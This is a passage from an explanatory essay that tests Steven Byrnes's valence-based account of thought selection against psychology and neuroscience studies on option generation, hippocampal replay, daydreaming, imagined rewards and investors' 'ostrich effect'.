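The reflex may itself come from value indirectly. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) suggests that people often use value to choose a rule of thumb, then follow the rule without considering value again. "Don't plan past a disaster" could be such a rule, since it usually saves effort and does little harm.

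### What comes to mind first

The planning game gave players their options, but in ordinary life people have to think of options before they can reject any. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) studied that earlier step in nine experiments with 3,972 US residents, reported in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*. They distinguish an option's cached value, an average of how good it has been in the past, from its value in the present situation.

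In one experiment, people imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, and then listed every dish that had crossed their minds. Among the 185 people analysed, 66% of the listed dishes were ones they liked more than average and 13% were ones they liked less. Only 49% suited the doctor's orders better than average, and 33% suited them worse. But 85% of the chosen dishes suited the orders well, and how much people generally liked a dish had no clear effect on which of the listed dishes they chose.

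Morris and colleagues asked another group how often they ate each dish, and found that liking was about three times as strong a predictor of what came to mind as frequency was. The comparison was needed because people eat what they like, so habit rather than value might bring a dish to mind.

A more controlled version used the months of the year. Volunteers learned by trial and error that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points. Then they had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The instructions stressed that the points were useless for this task, but months with more points still came to mind more often. The effect was modest. Based on the slope fitted to the first 324 people, a 12-point month had about 40% higher odds of coming to mind than a 1-point month. In a repeat with 373 people, the odds were about 26% higher. Among the months that came to mind, points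 made no detectable difference to which one people chose.

People also find it hard to reverse this tendency. When Morris and colleagues asked people which dinner they would least want, dishes they liked kept coming to mind. This was more than six times as likely as disliked dishes coming to mind when people looked for the dinner they would most want. If people used value only as a label for searching memory, they should find the worst dinner as easily as the best.

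Two results fit the pattern less well. The months with the fewest points also came to mind slightly more often than middling ones. And when every month lost points, the months that lost the fewest were not detectably more likely to come to mind than those that lost the most. Morris and colleagues suggest that extreme values may attract thought whether good or bad, or that only past gains affect what comes to mind.

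They also used simulations to explore why a mind might work like this. Suppose an agent has 1,025 units of time and 1,000 possible actions. Working out what an action is worth today takes 1 unit, and doing it takes 25. An agent that evaluates every action picks the best one but has time to do it only once, while an agent that relies entirely on past value can act 41 times but often chooses badly. Whenever past value was an imperfect guide, the agents that earned most used it to pick between 2 and 12 actions, then worked out what each was worth today.

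Under Byrnes's rule, the brain evaluates a thought after it occurs, whereas these experiments concern which thoughts occur. He connects the two by supposing that the brain gradually learns to stop producing thoughts that it keeps dropping. The experiments support this part of his account, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the brain drops a thought. They also rely on people accurately remembering what occurred to them.

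Which thoughts come to mind depends on likelihood as well as value. In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) asked people for the first number they thought of for 40 everyday quantities. For hours of television in a day, one group judged the average to be 3.4 and another judged the ideal to be 1.6. The first number to come to mind averaged 2.9. For 26 of the 40 quantities, the mean first number fell between the average and the ideal.

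In a second experiment, 400 people read about an invented hobby called flubbing and saw how many minutes 100 others had spent on it. Half learned that long sessions were unhealthy, and half that more was always better. The first number of minutes that came to mind averaged 34 in the group told long sessions were unhealthy and 60 in the other group. The product of how common an amount was and how good it was fit the answers better than a weighted sum of the two. A follow-up replaced the health information with irrelevant facts about altitude, which shifted people's answers much less.

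Under such a product rule, the woman with the tax letter would mostly think of leaflets. Suppose she gives a bill a 30% chance, a leaflet 65% and a refund 5%, and rates how good each would be as 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The products are 0.06, 0.39 and 0.05, which add up to 0.5, so 78% of her thoughts would be of leaflets, 12% of bills and 10% of refunds. Bills would make up only 12% of her thoughts even though she believes there is a 30% chance of one.

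### A gate for thoughts

If brains do select thoughts by value, the structures most likely to be responsible are the basal ganglia, a group deep in the brain that helps start and hold back movements. Many neuroscientists think the same circuits also control what enters working memory, the small store of things a person is holding in mind. *Human subthalamic nucleus activity during non-motor decision making* (2017) gives the example of meeting someone at a dinner party and deciding whether their name is worth trying to remember.

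In the best-known model of working memory, the prefrontal cortex holds the contents and the striatum, the main entrance to the basal ganglia, opens a gate to let new ones in. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2025) simulates how dopamine could train this gate. When a result is better than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the "Go" neurons that admitted the item. When a result is worse, a dip in dopamine strengthens the "NoGo" neurons that would have kept it out. These are the reward prediction errors of reinforcement learning, used here to learn what to hold in mind instead of how to act.

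That training scheme is a computer model, but there is direct evidence for part of the anatomy. According to the review *The active construction of the visual world* (2017), damage to the caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum, can impair tasks that require an animal to remember something through a delay. Some caudate neurons also fire more when an animal moves its eyes to a remembered place. People whose striatum can make more dopamine tend to have larger working memory spans, though this is only a correlation.

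Recent brain scans complicate the idea of a gate. Trutti, Sjoerds and colleagues used an unusually powerful scanner while people watched a series of Xs and Os (*Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI*, 2025). A red frame told people to remember the new letter, and a blue frame told them only to compare it with the one in memory. On the switch from blue to red, when the gate should open, the data were about five times more likely if the striatum was inactive than if it was active. An earlier study with a weaker scanner had found the striatum active at this switch. In the 2025 study, the striatum and the midbrain areas that produce dopamine did respond when a new letter replaced the old one in memory.

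The basal ganglia therefore seem to help swap one item for another, which is roughly what Byrnes's account requires. But this kind of scanner measures blood oxygen, not dopamine, and participants had no reason to prefer an X to an O. They swapped letters because the frame cued them to. The claim that brains swap out a thought because it is unappealing still rests on an analogy with movement.

Byrnes thinks that in very simple animals, valence is the combined firing of a group of dopamine neurons. In mammals, he thinks this is only roughly true and needs many qualifications. Herd, who spent a research career on dopamine and higher cognition, says a vast body of experiments is consistent with the theory but doesn't firmly establish that dopamine signals valence.

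### Thinking where thinking helps

A commenter on Byrnes's work suggested what seemed a more obvious way to design a mind. It would still have a learned value function, but a separate estimator would direct attention, by predicting how much better things would get if the mind went on thinking about a subject:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{expected value after more thought} - \text{expected value now}}{\text{effort of thinking}}$$

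Under this rule, the brain gives priority to bad news whenever thinking about it can improve matters. A subject has low priority only if nothing can be done about it, whether it is pleasant or unpleasant.

When a rat pauses in a maze, cells in its hippocampus that normally mark places often fire in quick sequence, as if the rat were running a route. In *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, Mattar and Daw (2018) propose that the brain replays memories like these in order of how much extra reward they would bring through better choices. A memory's priority is its gain multiplied by its need. Gain is how much more reward the animal would earn at a place if replay changed what it did there, and need is how often the animal can expect to be at that place, with visits further in the future counting for less.

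Suppose a rat can turn left for food worth 2 or right for food worth 4, so it usually turns right. It then discovers food worth 10 on the left. Replaying this would change its choice from a reward of 4 to one of 10, a gain of 6. Had the new food been worth 3, the rat would still turn right and the gain would be 0, however surprising the discovery. Now suppose the rat had been turning left for a reward of 10 and meets a shock there, worth −5. Replaying the shock would switch it from −5 to 4, a gain of 9. Here the bad news deserves more replay than the good, because it changes more. (If the rat expects to face the junction about three times, the need is 3 and the priorities are 18 and 27.)

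The rule also explains the direction of replay. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), an unexpected reward makes the steps that led to it worth updating, so the sequence runs backwards from the reward. Before a run, gains differ little and need mostly determines the order, so the sequence runs forwards along the places the animal is about to visit.

Evidence from people and rats is mixed. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful, as Mattar and Daw would expect. But after learning the outcome, people replayed more of the paths they had visited less recently, apparently to keep memories from fading. In *Hippocampal representations of alternative possibilities are flexibly generated to meet cognitive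 demands*, rats foraging among patches represented nearby alternative paths in proportion to their relative value, which fits selection by value, and these representations predicted what the rats did next. Alternatives in distant patches appeared mostly while the rats were revising their estimates of value, which fits selection by usefulness.

*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (2023) fits poorly with both rules. Four rats learned that some arms of a maze gave shocks, and their replays favoured neither the safe arms nor the dangerous ones. Most replays happened while a rat waited at the reward site, and the study concludes that the rats probably weren't using them to plan a route. A replay is also a brief burst of activity in one brain region, and it is unclear whether that counts as a thought in Byrnes's sense.

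### The lump

Suppose a man finds a lump under his arm that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous lump is worth −100 if untreated and −10 if a doctor treats it early, and the visit itself is worth −1. Doing nothing then has an expected value of −10, and going to the doctor has an expected value of −2, so thinking about the lump is worth 8 if it leads him to go. If no treatment existed, the visit would make things worse by 1, and thinking about the lump would gain him nothing. A mind that chose its thoughts by their usefulness would therefore dwell on the lump only if it was treatable.

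Byrnes's rule gives a different result. The man was thinking about lunch, which had a value of 0, and the thought "this could be cancer" lowers the value to −10. The thought is very unappealing, so he drops it. The possibility of treatment makes no difference because he never gets as far as thinking about it.

Another suggestion in the same exchange was that valence might track improvement, so that even a vague idea of avoiding a disaster would be appealing. This works if the man is already thinking of cancer, at −10, because "a doctor could deal with this" then takes him to −2, an improvement of 8, and he keeps the thought. But if his wife mentions the doctor while he is thinking about lunch, the same thought takes him from 0 to −2 and he drops it. Something has to keep the danger in mind long enough for the remedy to look good by comparison. Byrnes says involuntary attention, in this case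 anxiety, does this.

| | Treatable, no appointment yet | Treatable, appointment booked | Untreatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence without anxiety | Avoids the subject | Avoids the subject | Avoids the subject |
| Valence with anxiety | Keeps returning to it | Keeps returning to it | Keeps returning to it |
| Usefulness of thinking | Thinks hard about it | Stops thinking about it | Stops thinking about it |

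Two everyday behaviors are hard to explain with the rule of usefulness. Some people ignore a lump that a doctor could easily treat, and many people who have booked an appointment keep worrying until the day comes, even though more thought can't help. Mattar and Daw suggest that rumination may come from a fault in the mechanism that sets priorities. That is possible, but it doesn't explain the fault.

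That rule better explains calm attention to bad possibilities, such as the doctor's own careful thinking about the lump. Byrnes has to say that solving the problem appeals to the doctor. In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, including Herd (2014), argue that people generally handle threats this way. They write that "Aversive goal is an oxymoron", because a person in a bad situation adopts the goal of escaping it, and progress towards escape is as motivating as progress towards a treat. They also think people weigh costs most critically when choosing a goal and much less once they have started pursuing it. That would explain why a man might put off the phone call for weeks and then, after making it, work briskly through every form and test.

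### Thoughts that nobody asked for

Much of a person's thinking isn't about any decision. Minds wander for between 10% and 50% of waking hours, according to estimates in *Is the intentionality of mind wandering associated with the combined dimensions of temporal orientation and emotional valence?* (2026). In that literature, "valence" means a thought's emotional tone rather than Byrnes's signal, so an unpleasant wandering thought doesn't by itself refute him.

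*A primer on meta-awareness of mind wandering in schizotypy and schizophrenia* (2025) reports a finding by Andrews-Hanna and colleagues that people whose wandering thoughts were more negative and more personally significant scored higher on measures of depression and low mood. In the planning game, players with more depressive symptoms were quicker to stop planning after a large loss, though all were healthy volunteers with mild symptoms at most. It seems odd that gloomier people would both dwell on bad things and stop planning sooner when they encounter one.

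However, stopping a train of thought at a loss cuts off only the thoughts that would have come after it. A man who stops at "this could be cancer" never gets to "and they usually catch it in time", so the next time he thinks about the lump he starts from the frightening part again. This could make his thoughts gloomier even if his brain doesn't favour gloomy thoughts. This explanation is a guess, because the game didn't record what players thought about between rounds, and the mind-wandering reports didn't measure planning.

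### From plans to guesses about the world

There is good evidence that an option's past value affects whether it comes to mind during planning, and that a large loss cuts planning short. Both effects persist when they are unhelpful, which is hard to explain if attention goes where thinking is most useful. There is much weaker evidence that a single signal evaluates every thought. Stopping at a large loss, recalling options that were valuable in the past, and choosing by present value seem to involve at least three influences, which can conflict.

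Byrnes needs more than this, because "it's only a leaflet" is a guess about what is already in the envelope, not an option that anyone can choose. Patterson, Operskalski and Barbey (2015), in *Motivated explanation*, divide the search for an explanation into three steps that produce candidates, such as searching memory, and six that judge them, such as weighing evidence, and argue that motives can enter at every step. A person may ask first whether a favoured view is defensible, find decent reasons, and then lose the motivation to look for reasons against it. The order of the search then produces wishful thinking, without any unwelcome thought having to come up and be dropped.

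The flubbing experiment comes closest to testing a belief. After giving the first number that came to mind, people estimated the average of the amounts they had seen. Both groups had seen the same amounts, but those who had learned that flubbing was unhealthy estimated 41 minutes, and those who had learned that it was healthy estimated 49. This gap of about 9 minutes is a third of the 27-minute gap between the groups' first numbers. If people estimate an average by recalling a few examples, and good examples come to mind more easily, their estimate will shift toward the good examples even if their brains recorded every amount correctly. This would be an example of Byrnes's loophole in memory.

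The drift has other possible causes, though. Bear and colleagues asked for the first number that came to mind before asking for the average, so the first answer may have pulled the second towards it. People can also learn that a hobby is healthy without wishing that strangers did more of it. None of these experiments asked people which explanations occurred to them for something they cared about. If explanations come to mind the way ideas for dinner do, the man will think of "a harmless cyst" before "cancer", and then judge the cyst theory on its merits. The amount of harm depends on whether he also considers the other explanations, as he would immediately if a doctor gave him a list.

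## Why pleasant fantasies persist without taking over

People daydream about cake, but they also go out and buy it. This is puzzling if the brain simply keeps high-valence thoughts and drops the rest, because imagining cake is pleasant and takes much less effort than buying some. Someone with such a brain seems likely to get stuck on the fantasy and never buy any cake. Byrnes therefore has to explain both why plans usually displace fantasies and why daydreams persist when most of them lead to nothing.

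### From a daydream to a plan

Byrnes's example is prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake covered in marzipan, which he ate once and has wanted again ever since. Before trying it, he would have sincerely said that it would be really good, but the learned predictors that evaluate his thoughts predicted something only mildly nice. The taste set off a much stronger reaction in his brainstem, which corrected the predictors. Any thought that includes eating prinsesstårta has been more appealing since then, though his belief about the cake barely changed.

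Thoughts about eating the cake can be more or less "real", in Byrnes's word. They run from idle musing, through a hypothetical plan to get a slice and a decision to get one, to a forkful on its way to the mouth. The most real thoughts often come just before the actual cake, and the less real ones often come just before more real ones. Temporal-difference learning, which moves the value of each state towards the value of whatever follows it, therefore spreads the value of the taste back along the scale, and some of it gets lost at every step. With invented numbers and no discounting, the scale might look like this:

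| Thought | What tends to follow | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A forkful near the mouth | The taste, a reward of 10 | 10 |
| A decision to buy a slice | Cake, nine times in ten | 9 |
| A workable plan | A decision, two times in three | 6 |
| An idle image of cake | A workable plan, one time in five | 1.2 |

Byrnes thinks people learn this pattern in a general form very early in life. When an adult discovers a new cake, the whole scale becomes appealing at once, and she doesn't have to buy it dozens of times before the idea of buying it appeals to her.

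When her thoughts move from the idle image to the plan, the valence rises from 1.2 to 6, and the plan tends to replace the image. When they drift back, the valence falls, and the plan tends to replace the image again. In *Value loading in the human brain*, the 2021 version of the example, Byrnes called this a ratchet. The brain kept a thought if it produced a positive reward prediction error, meaning it had to be an improvement. In his current version, the brain keeps any thought with positive valence. Taken strictly, that rule would let an idle image worth 1.2 stay indefinitely, so he also needs higher-valence thoughts to replace lower ones once they come to mind, which he says they tend to do.

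### The objection that changed the example

In versions of the example up to 2024, Byrnes suggested that the scale measured how strongly a thought activated the concept "me eating prinsesstårta". He loosely compared this to the probability of eating the cake. If a plan needs three things to go right and each has a 50% chance, the probability is 12.5%, so the concept should be only weakly active and the thought only slightly appealing. A plan more likely to succeed would activate the concept more.

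Eli Tyre, a reader, pointed out that a thought can strongly activate a concept without making the thing itself likely. Vividly imagining a mouthful of cake surely activates the concept of cake more than opening a map to find a cash machine, even if the cash is for eggs and milk to bake one. Yet the trip to the cash machine is far more likely to end in cake. If valence followed activation, the baker would keep imagining cake instead of making it, and the original objection would stand.

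Byrnes replied that signals somewhere in the cortex must distinguish fantasies from workable plans, since people can tell by introspection which they are having. Whatever those signals are, the value function can learn to use them to predict good outcomes. In January 2026 he rewrote the passage, thanked Tyre, and withdrew his old explanation of what makes a thought "real", which he now finds dubious. He still suspects that strength of activation is part of it, but says the rest of his account doesn't depend on what makes a thought "real".

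That seems right. A learner doesn't need to be told which feature separates plans from daydreams, as long as some feature does and the learner has access to it. But the answer to the objection now depends on a signal that nobody has identified, and Byrnes's only evidence that it exists is introspection. It would help to know how reliable the signal is, because a person who can't tell a workable plan from an elaborate daydream would value both equally, and may spend years planning a business without starting it.

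Another reader asked why people stay on one subject, when someone planning to buy a cake could switch at any moment to the equally pleasant thought of lying under a weighted blanket, then to something else, and never get anything done. Byrnes answered that the blanket is less appealing than it sounds. He thinks people feel a burst of pleasure when they get under it and a burst of displeasure when they leave, but little in between, so the mind soon wanders. Unlike the thought of lying under a blanket, a plan for getting cake has a step ahead that is better than the present one.

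### What a fantasy is worth

The same learning rule that favours plans should gradually devalue fantasies that are never followed by reward. Suppose a daydream about cake starts with a value of 5 and is always followed by a neutral thought and no reward. With a learning rate of 0.2, each repetition removes a fifth of its remaining value. After ten repetitions the value is 5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.5, and the daydream has lost most of its appeal.

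Byrnes gives two reasons why this doesn't happen to fantasies in general. Some fantasies lead to plans, as in the table, and imagining can itself trigger reward. For example, he notes that a man alone in bed can make himself laugh by thinking of something funny, and the laughter is pleasant although nothing has happened in the room.

Suppose each daydream gives a reward of 0.5 in itself, and one in five leads to a plan worth 6, while the others end in a neutral thought. Its value then settles where the average correction is zero:

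$$V = 0.5 + 0.2 \times 6 + 0.8 \times 0 = 1.7$$

The daydream is more appealing than a neutral thought but much less appealing than the plan, so it fills idle moments and gives way when a plan comes up. A fantasy that can never lead to a plan, such as a conversation with someone who has died, settles at 0.5, which is still above zero. Byrnes says his account explains pining for unattainable goals, among other things.

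This result depends heavily on the assumption that one daydream in five leads to a plan, and the rate probably varies between people. Many may never ask how to bring their fantasies about. If only one daydream in fifty leads to a plan, the value is 0.62, and nearly all of it comes from the pleasure of imagining. The rate may also vary by subject. Someone might look up restaurants after most of her fantasies about dinner, but never make a plan after imagining herself as a famous singer.

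Two other features of Byrnes's model slow the decline of useless fantasies. First, he thinks the brain sometimes skips the correction. If a phone alarm interrupts a student who is working on an equation, the sudden thought of an appointment isn't evidence about whether her last step was a good idea, so her brain should learn nothing from the change of subject. Daydreams often end in interruptions too. If half of the ten repetitions don't count, the value falls only to 5 × 0.8⁵, or about 1.6.

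The other is that a fantasy can confirm itself for as long as it lasts. As with the tax letter, innate circuits adopt the value function's guess as the actual valence. While the thought stays the same, the guess matches the signal it has just produced, so the error is zero and nothing changes. Byrnes illustrates this with a story by the therapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher told him to stand on top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, and then the fear suddenly vanished for good. On Byrnes's reading, the brainstem eventually overruled the prediction of danger because nothing was happening, and later predictions changed as a result. Similarly, he says that if the body has been making digestive enzymes for a long time and no food has arrived, innate circuits overrule the prediction of a meal and stop production.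 Boredom might end a long daydream in a similar way.

### Learning from events that never happened

If imagining can produce reward, people should learn from imagined events much as they do from real ones. Benoit, Paulus and Schacter (2019) tested this in *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*. Each volunteer named people they liked a lot, people they disliked a lot, and everyday places from their own life, such as a gym or a lift. The researchers paired places the volunteer felt neutral about with either a liked or a disliked person. The volunteer repeatedly imagined meeting each person at the matching place while in a brain scanner, and afterwards rated all the places again.

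Volunteers raised their ratings of places more after imagining meeting someone they liked there than after imagining meeting someone they disliked. The difference was large, at 0.87 standard deviations, but the sample was only 18 people after the researchers excluded 12. In a preregistered repeat with 30 people, the difference was 0.69. During the imagined meetings, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that tracks how much people value things, was higher when the volunteer liked the person more, and it predicted how much the place's rating would rise.

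The meetings at the gym and the other places were only imagined, so the places gained value purely from fantasy. Surprisingly, places paired with disliked people also became more popular, but by a smaller amount. Imagining a place may make it more likeable whatever people imagine happening there, perhaps because it becomes more familiar.

Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, looked at the learning step by step. First, 49 volunteers listed acquaintances, and the researchers picked some about whom each volunteer felt neutral. On each of 96 trials, volunteers chose between two of these acquaintances, trying to pick the one who would lead to a more pleasant imagined scene. They then read a sentence describing a scene, such as the person wishing them well on their birthday or returning their bike broken, imagined it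 for eight seconds and rated how pleasant it was. The scenes were pleasant 80% of the time for some acquaintances and 30% for others.

All 49 volunteers came to choose the acquaintances with better imagined scenes more than half the time. They also liked these people more afterwards, and those who chose them most often tended to show the biggest increase. The value update from reinforcement learning, with rated pleasantness as the reward, described the choices better than the alternatives, including a model in which people simply repeated earlier choices, and was the best model for 32 of the 49 volunteers. Activity in the ventral striatum, which responds to reward prediction errors in experiments with real rewards, tracked the prediction errors the model calculated from the imagined scenes.

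This is good evidence that imagined pleasure can act as a reward, but weaker evidence about daydreams, because the experimenters wrote the scenes. A volunteer couldn't know whether the next sentence would bring birthday wishes or a broken bike, so the scene could surprise her. People are harder to surprise with stories they make up themselves. Dabas and colleagues argue that the imagining mattered, not just the sentence, because striatal activity fitted the whole eight seconds of imagining better than the moment when the sentence appeared, but the volunteers still didn't choose what to imagine.

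Participants also did not come to like acquaintances less after imagining them in mostly neutral or unpleasant scenes. Dabas and colleagues suggest that those scenes were less vivid or not unpleasant enough, or that repeated imagining raised liking and offset the loss. For Byrnes's account, the important question is whether a fantasy loses value when the real event never follows. Neither experiment lasted long enough to test that, and both measured the appeal of the people and places in the fantasy rather than of the fantasy itself.

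Value also seems to affect how people imagine. In *Reward and Novelty Enhance Imagination of Future Events in a Motivational-Episodic Network* (2015), volunteers imagined future events based on words, some of which they had learned to associate with reward. They rated the events built on rewarded words as somewhat more vivid, although this effect was only a strong trend, and imagining those events involved the striatum and the midbrain areas that contain dopamine neurons. In the experiment by Dabas and colleagues, scenes with the favoured acquaintances felt more strongly pleasant or unpleasant when volunteers imagined them more vividly. Together these results suggest a possible loop in which valuing something makes a person imagine it more vividly, which makes her enjoy it more and so value it more. Unless something stops this loop, the modest value of 1.7 calculated for the daydream is too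 low.

### Why people tire of their own company

Imagination doesn't seem to offer unlimited pleasure, since people often don't enjoy being alone with nothing to do but think. In 2014 Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported that when they left people alone to think for several minutes, about half rated their enjoyment no higher than the middle of the scale. In one of the studies, the only thing in reach was a button that gave an electric shock, which all the participants had earlier said they would pay to avoid. During 15 minutes alone, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women pressed it at least once. In 2019 Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues found that people in 11 countries enjoyed solitary activities such as reading more than just thinking.

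About half the people in Wilson's studies enjoyed their time alone, so these results don't show that fantasy is unpleasant. But Byrnes now has to explain why people sometimes can't daydream enough to fill 15 minutes, as well as why they don't daydream all day.

Ainslie (2013), a psychiatrist who studies addiction and self-control, thinks people can create reward in their own heads, without any physical stimulus or prospect of one, but are limited by appetite. Byrnes gives an example of ordinary appetite, saying that when he is nauseous, even ordering prinsesstårta for next week feels unappealing, although he knows he will want it by then. Ainslie also treats curiosity, suspense and interest as appetites. An imagined triumph is enjoyable only while there is some appetite for it, and enjoying it uses up that appetite.

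He distinguishes two ways in which imagined pleasures wear out. Fatigue passes with rest, as when someone tires of solitaire after several games and wants to play again the next day. Habituation lasts, so a joke never regains the force it had the first time, because the listener has learned what is coming. If a daydream's intrinsic value of 0.5 wears out through habituation, its total value drops from 1.7 to 1.2, and the value of a fantasy with no prospect of a plan drops to zero. Someone who wants to keep enjoying that fantasy then has to invent new episodes.

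People could in principle manage their appetites sensibly, by waiting until a fantasy would be most enjoyable. Ainslie thinks that impatience prevents this. In his account, the value of a delayed reward is

$$\text{value now} = \frac{\text{value if immediate}}{1 + k \times \text{delay}}$$

where $k$ measures impatience. Suppose the woman with the tax letter is imagining a week in Lisbon. She can skip straight to the view from the terrace for a reward of 2, or spend three minutes on the journey first, which would make the view worth 5. With $k = 1$ per minute, the longer version is worth 5 / 4 = 1.25 to her now, so she skips to the view. Ten minutes earlier, the short version would have been worth 2 / 11, or 0.18, and the longer one 5 / 14, or 0.36, so she would have preferred to wait. Discounting by a constant factor per minute, as in the standard value function, can't produce this reversal,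 because the ratio between the two values stays the same as they draw near.

Someone who wants to eat fewer biscuits can put them on a high shelf, but she can't put her thoughts out of reach. Ainslie proposes that people instead tie their imagined pleasures to events they don't control. A solitaire player could cheat, but she has learned that cheating makes winning worthless. Only a win within the rules is satisfying, because such wins are fairly rare and she can't be sure of one in advance. Ainslie speculates that children learn this through years of make-believe, as they find that rewarding themselves at will spoils the reward almost at once.

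He gives the example of an eccentric billionaire who offers a million dollars to anyone who can make the next turn of a card extremely important to them, whatever the card is, as proven by physiological measurements. Nobody could collect the money, because people can't simply decide to be interested in something. Interest has to build gradually, as it often does for players who are gripped by a card game after an hour. *Endogenous reward is a bridge between social/cognitive and behavioral models of choice* (2025), a commentary by Ainslie, compares self-generated reward to paper money that keeps its value only if its owner doesn't print too much. As laboratory evidence, the commentary cites a study in which people divided their attention between chances to add up small numbers the way animals divide their effort between sources of food, although no one told them whether their sums were right.

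This explains the empty room better than Byrnes's account does alone. Nothing happens in the room that people could build a story around, so they quickly use up whatever interest they brought with them. The same idea may also explain why someone buys a lottery ticket when she could imagine being rich for free. The draw is a rare event outside her control, and in a book chapter on gambling, Ainslie treats the money partly as an excuse for the suspense.

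The weak point in Ainslie's theory is that appetite for a fantasy is hard to measure except by how much people enjoy it. Researchers can make an animal hungry by withholding food, then predict how hard it will work to eat. Ainslie admits that the appetite for self-generated reward is so hard to pin down that it has no common name. Until researchers can measure a person's appetite before she starts daydreaming, the theory can explain any boredom after the fact. Ainslie and Byrnes also disagree about why painful memories and fears hold attention. Ainslie thinks they offer a very brief reward that blocks other rewards, whereas Byrnes's explanation relies on involuntary attention.

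### When a fantasy becomes a belief

The woman at the sink can enjoy imagining Lisbon every evening for a month and still put the chance of a refund at 5%. Her world-model learns from sensory input, and imagining a terrace makes no prediction about what she will see in her kitchen. When she looks up and sees the sink, she has made no error to correct, so the fantasy can continue. For the same reason, the fantasy doesn't change her belief about the refund.

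This depends on her brain keeping track of which thoughts are imaginary. The simplest case is telling a mental image from something seen, for which Byrnes cites Hume and James's idea that imagination is like weak perception. Nadine Dijkstra, Stephen Fleming and colleagues found support for this idea in 2025 by asking people to look for faint patterns while imagining patterns. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region, predicted whether people judged a pattern to be real, and strong imagery could lead them to report seeing one that wasn't there. So the brain can mistake an image for a sight, at least when the sight would be barely visible. That doesn't explain the tax letter, because the woman never thinks she sees a refund cheque, and the question is how likely she thinks one is.

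Looking forward to an event she expects also differs from fantasy. In a 2020 experiment by Iigaya and colleagues, people chose whether to find out early that something pleasant was coming, and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the anticipation's value as estimated by a model. The same region tracked the value of imagined companions in the experiment by Benoit and colleagues. If anticipating a refund is more pleasant than merely picturing one, the woman has a reason to want to believe that it is coming, though wanting the belief isn't enough to produce it. The comfort models start from this reason.

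There is slight evidence that pleasant scenes seem more likely. In a study by Benoit and colleagues, volunteers imagined meeting people they liked and people they disliked, then judged the meetings with people they liked more plausible. But the liked people were also more familiar to them, and it is reasonable to think that one is more likely to run into a friend. The researchers also didn't ask about plausibility before the imagining, so they couldn't tell whether it had changed the volunteers' judgments.

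Planning usually tests a fantasy against the facts. Someone who goes from picturing a prinsesstårta to planning to buy one has to predict that the bakery sells it, and a phone call will show whether it does. If it doesn't, she will drop the plan but may keep the daydream. A fantasy that never becomes a plan isn't tested this way, so any false assumption in it can survive. A man who often imagines the success of his unwritten novel may go on believing that novels take about a month to write, because he has never tried to write one.

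A fantasy can also change a belief by affecting what else comes to mind, which is Byrnes's loophole again. Imagining the terrace in Lisbon may remind the woman of two refunds she received years ago, but not of the bills that came in other years, because they don't fit the scene. If each refund she remembers doubles the odds, they rise from 1 to 19 (5%) to 4 to 19 (about 17%). The image only brought up real memories and added no evidence of its own. She might then look up flights, and if she books one before opening the envelope, she is probably no longer just imagining the trip.

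## Do wishes change beliefs, or only the evidence people look at?

The accounts differ most in what they predict when people can't choose their evidence. The table compares their predictions for that situation and three others. "Only feelings at stake" means that a belief changes how a person feels while she waits, but not what happens to her.

| Account | People choose what to look at | Others fix the evidence | Only feelings at stake | Quick feedback |
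|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for appealing thoughts (Byrnes) | Bias, because people skip unwelcome evidence | No bias if they take in all of it equally | Bias, since no loss teaches them to check | Little bias, since checking pays |
| Partly trainable beliefs (Alexander) | Bias | Small bias | Bias, since distress can train beliefs | Small bias |
| Comfort limited by the evidence (Caplin and Leahy) | Bias, and people avoid evidence | Bias while doubt remains, larger for worse outcomes | Bias | Little bias, since little doubt remains |
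| Comfort limited by bad decisions (Brunnermeier and Parker) | Bias, but no avoidance | Bias while doubt remains, smaller if errors are costly | Large bias | Little bias, since little doubt remains |
| Short-sighted avoidance (Fox) | Avoidance, but accurate beliefs | No bias | Avoidance, but accurate beliefs | Less avoidance |
| Self-deception for persuasion (von Hippel and Trivers) | Bias if there is an audience | Bias if there is an audience | No bias without an audience | Little bias, since facts would expose it |

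### Investors who don't look

An investor who hears that the stock market fell yesterday can guess what happened to her savings, but she has to log in to see the exact figure. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, counted logins by Swedish pension savers and by customers of Vanguard, an American investment company. Both groups logged in more when the market was rising. For each extra 1% by which the index exceeded its average over the previous four days, the Swedish savers logged in 120 to 140 more times a day, an increase of just over 1%. Vanguard customers logged in 18,000 to 23,000 more times a day, an increase of about 4% to 6%. The pattern held even after the researchers accounted for people trading more in rising markets.

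Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Financial Attention*, followed 100,000 Vanguard retirement accounts through 2007 and 2008. Logins dropped by 9.5% after a day when the Dow Jones fell. The median investor logged in on 36 days and traded on only one, so most of the looking had little to do with trading. People who held only bonds looked more when stocks were down. The fall hadn't hurt them, so this is what one would expect if feelings drive how often people look. However, after a fall of more than about 3% in a day, logins rose above their level in a flat market. Byrnes could explain this by anxiety, but a crash also gives people a better reason to check.

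Bank customers behave similarly. In *The Ostrich in Us* (2017), Olafsson and Pagel found that people log in more when they have been paid or have cash, and less when they are in debt.

These figures show what people look at, not what they believe, so they fit both Fox's short-sighted learner and Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinker.

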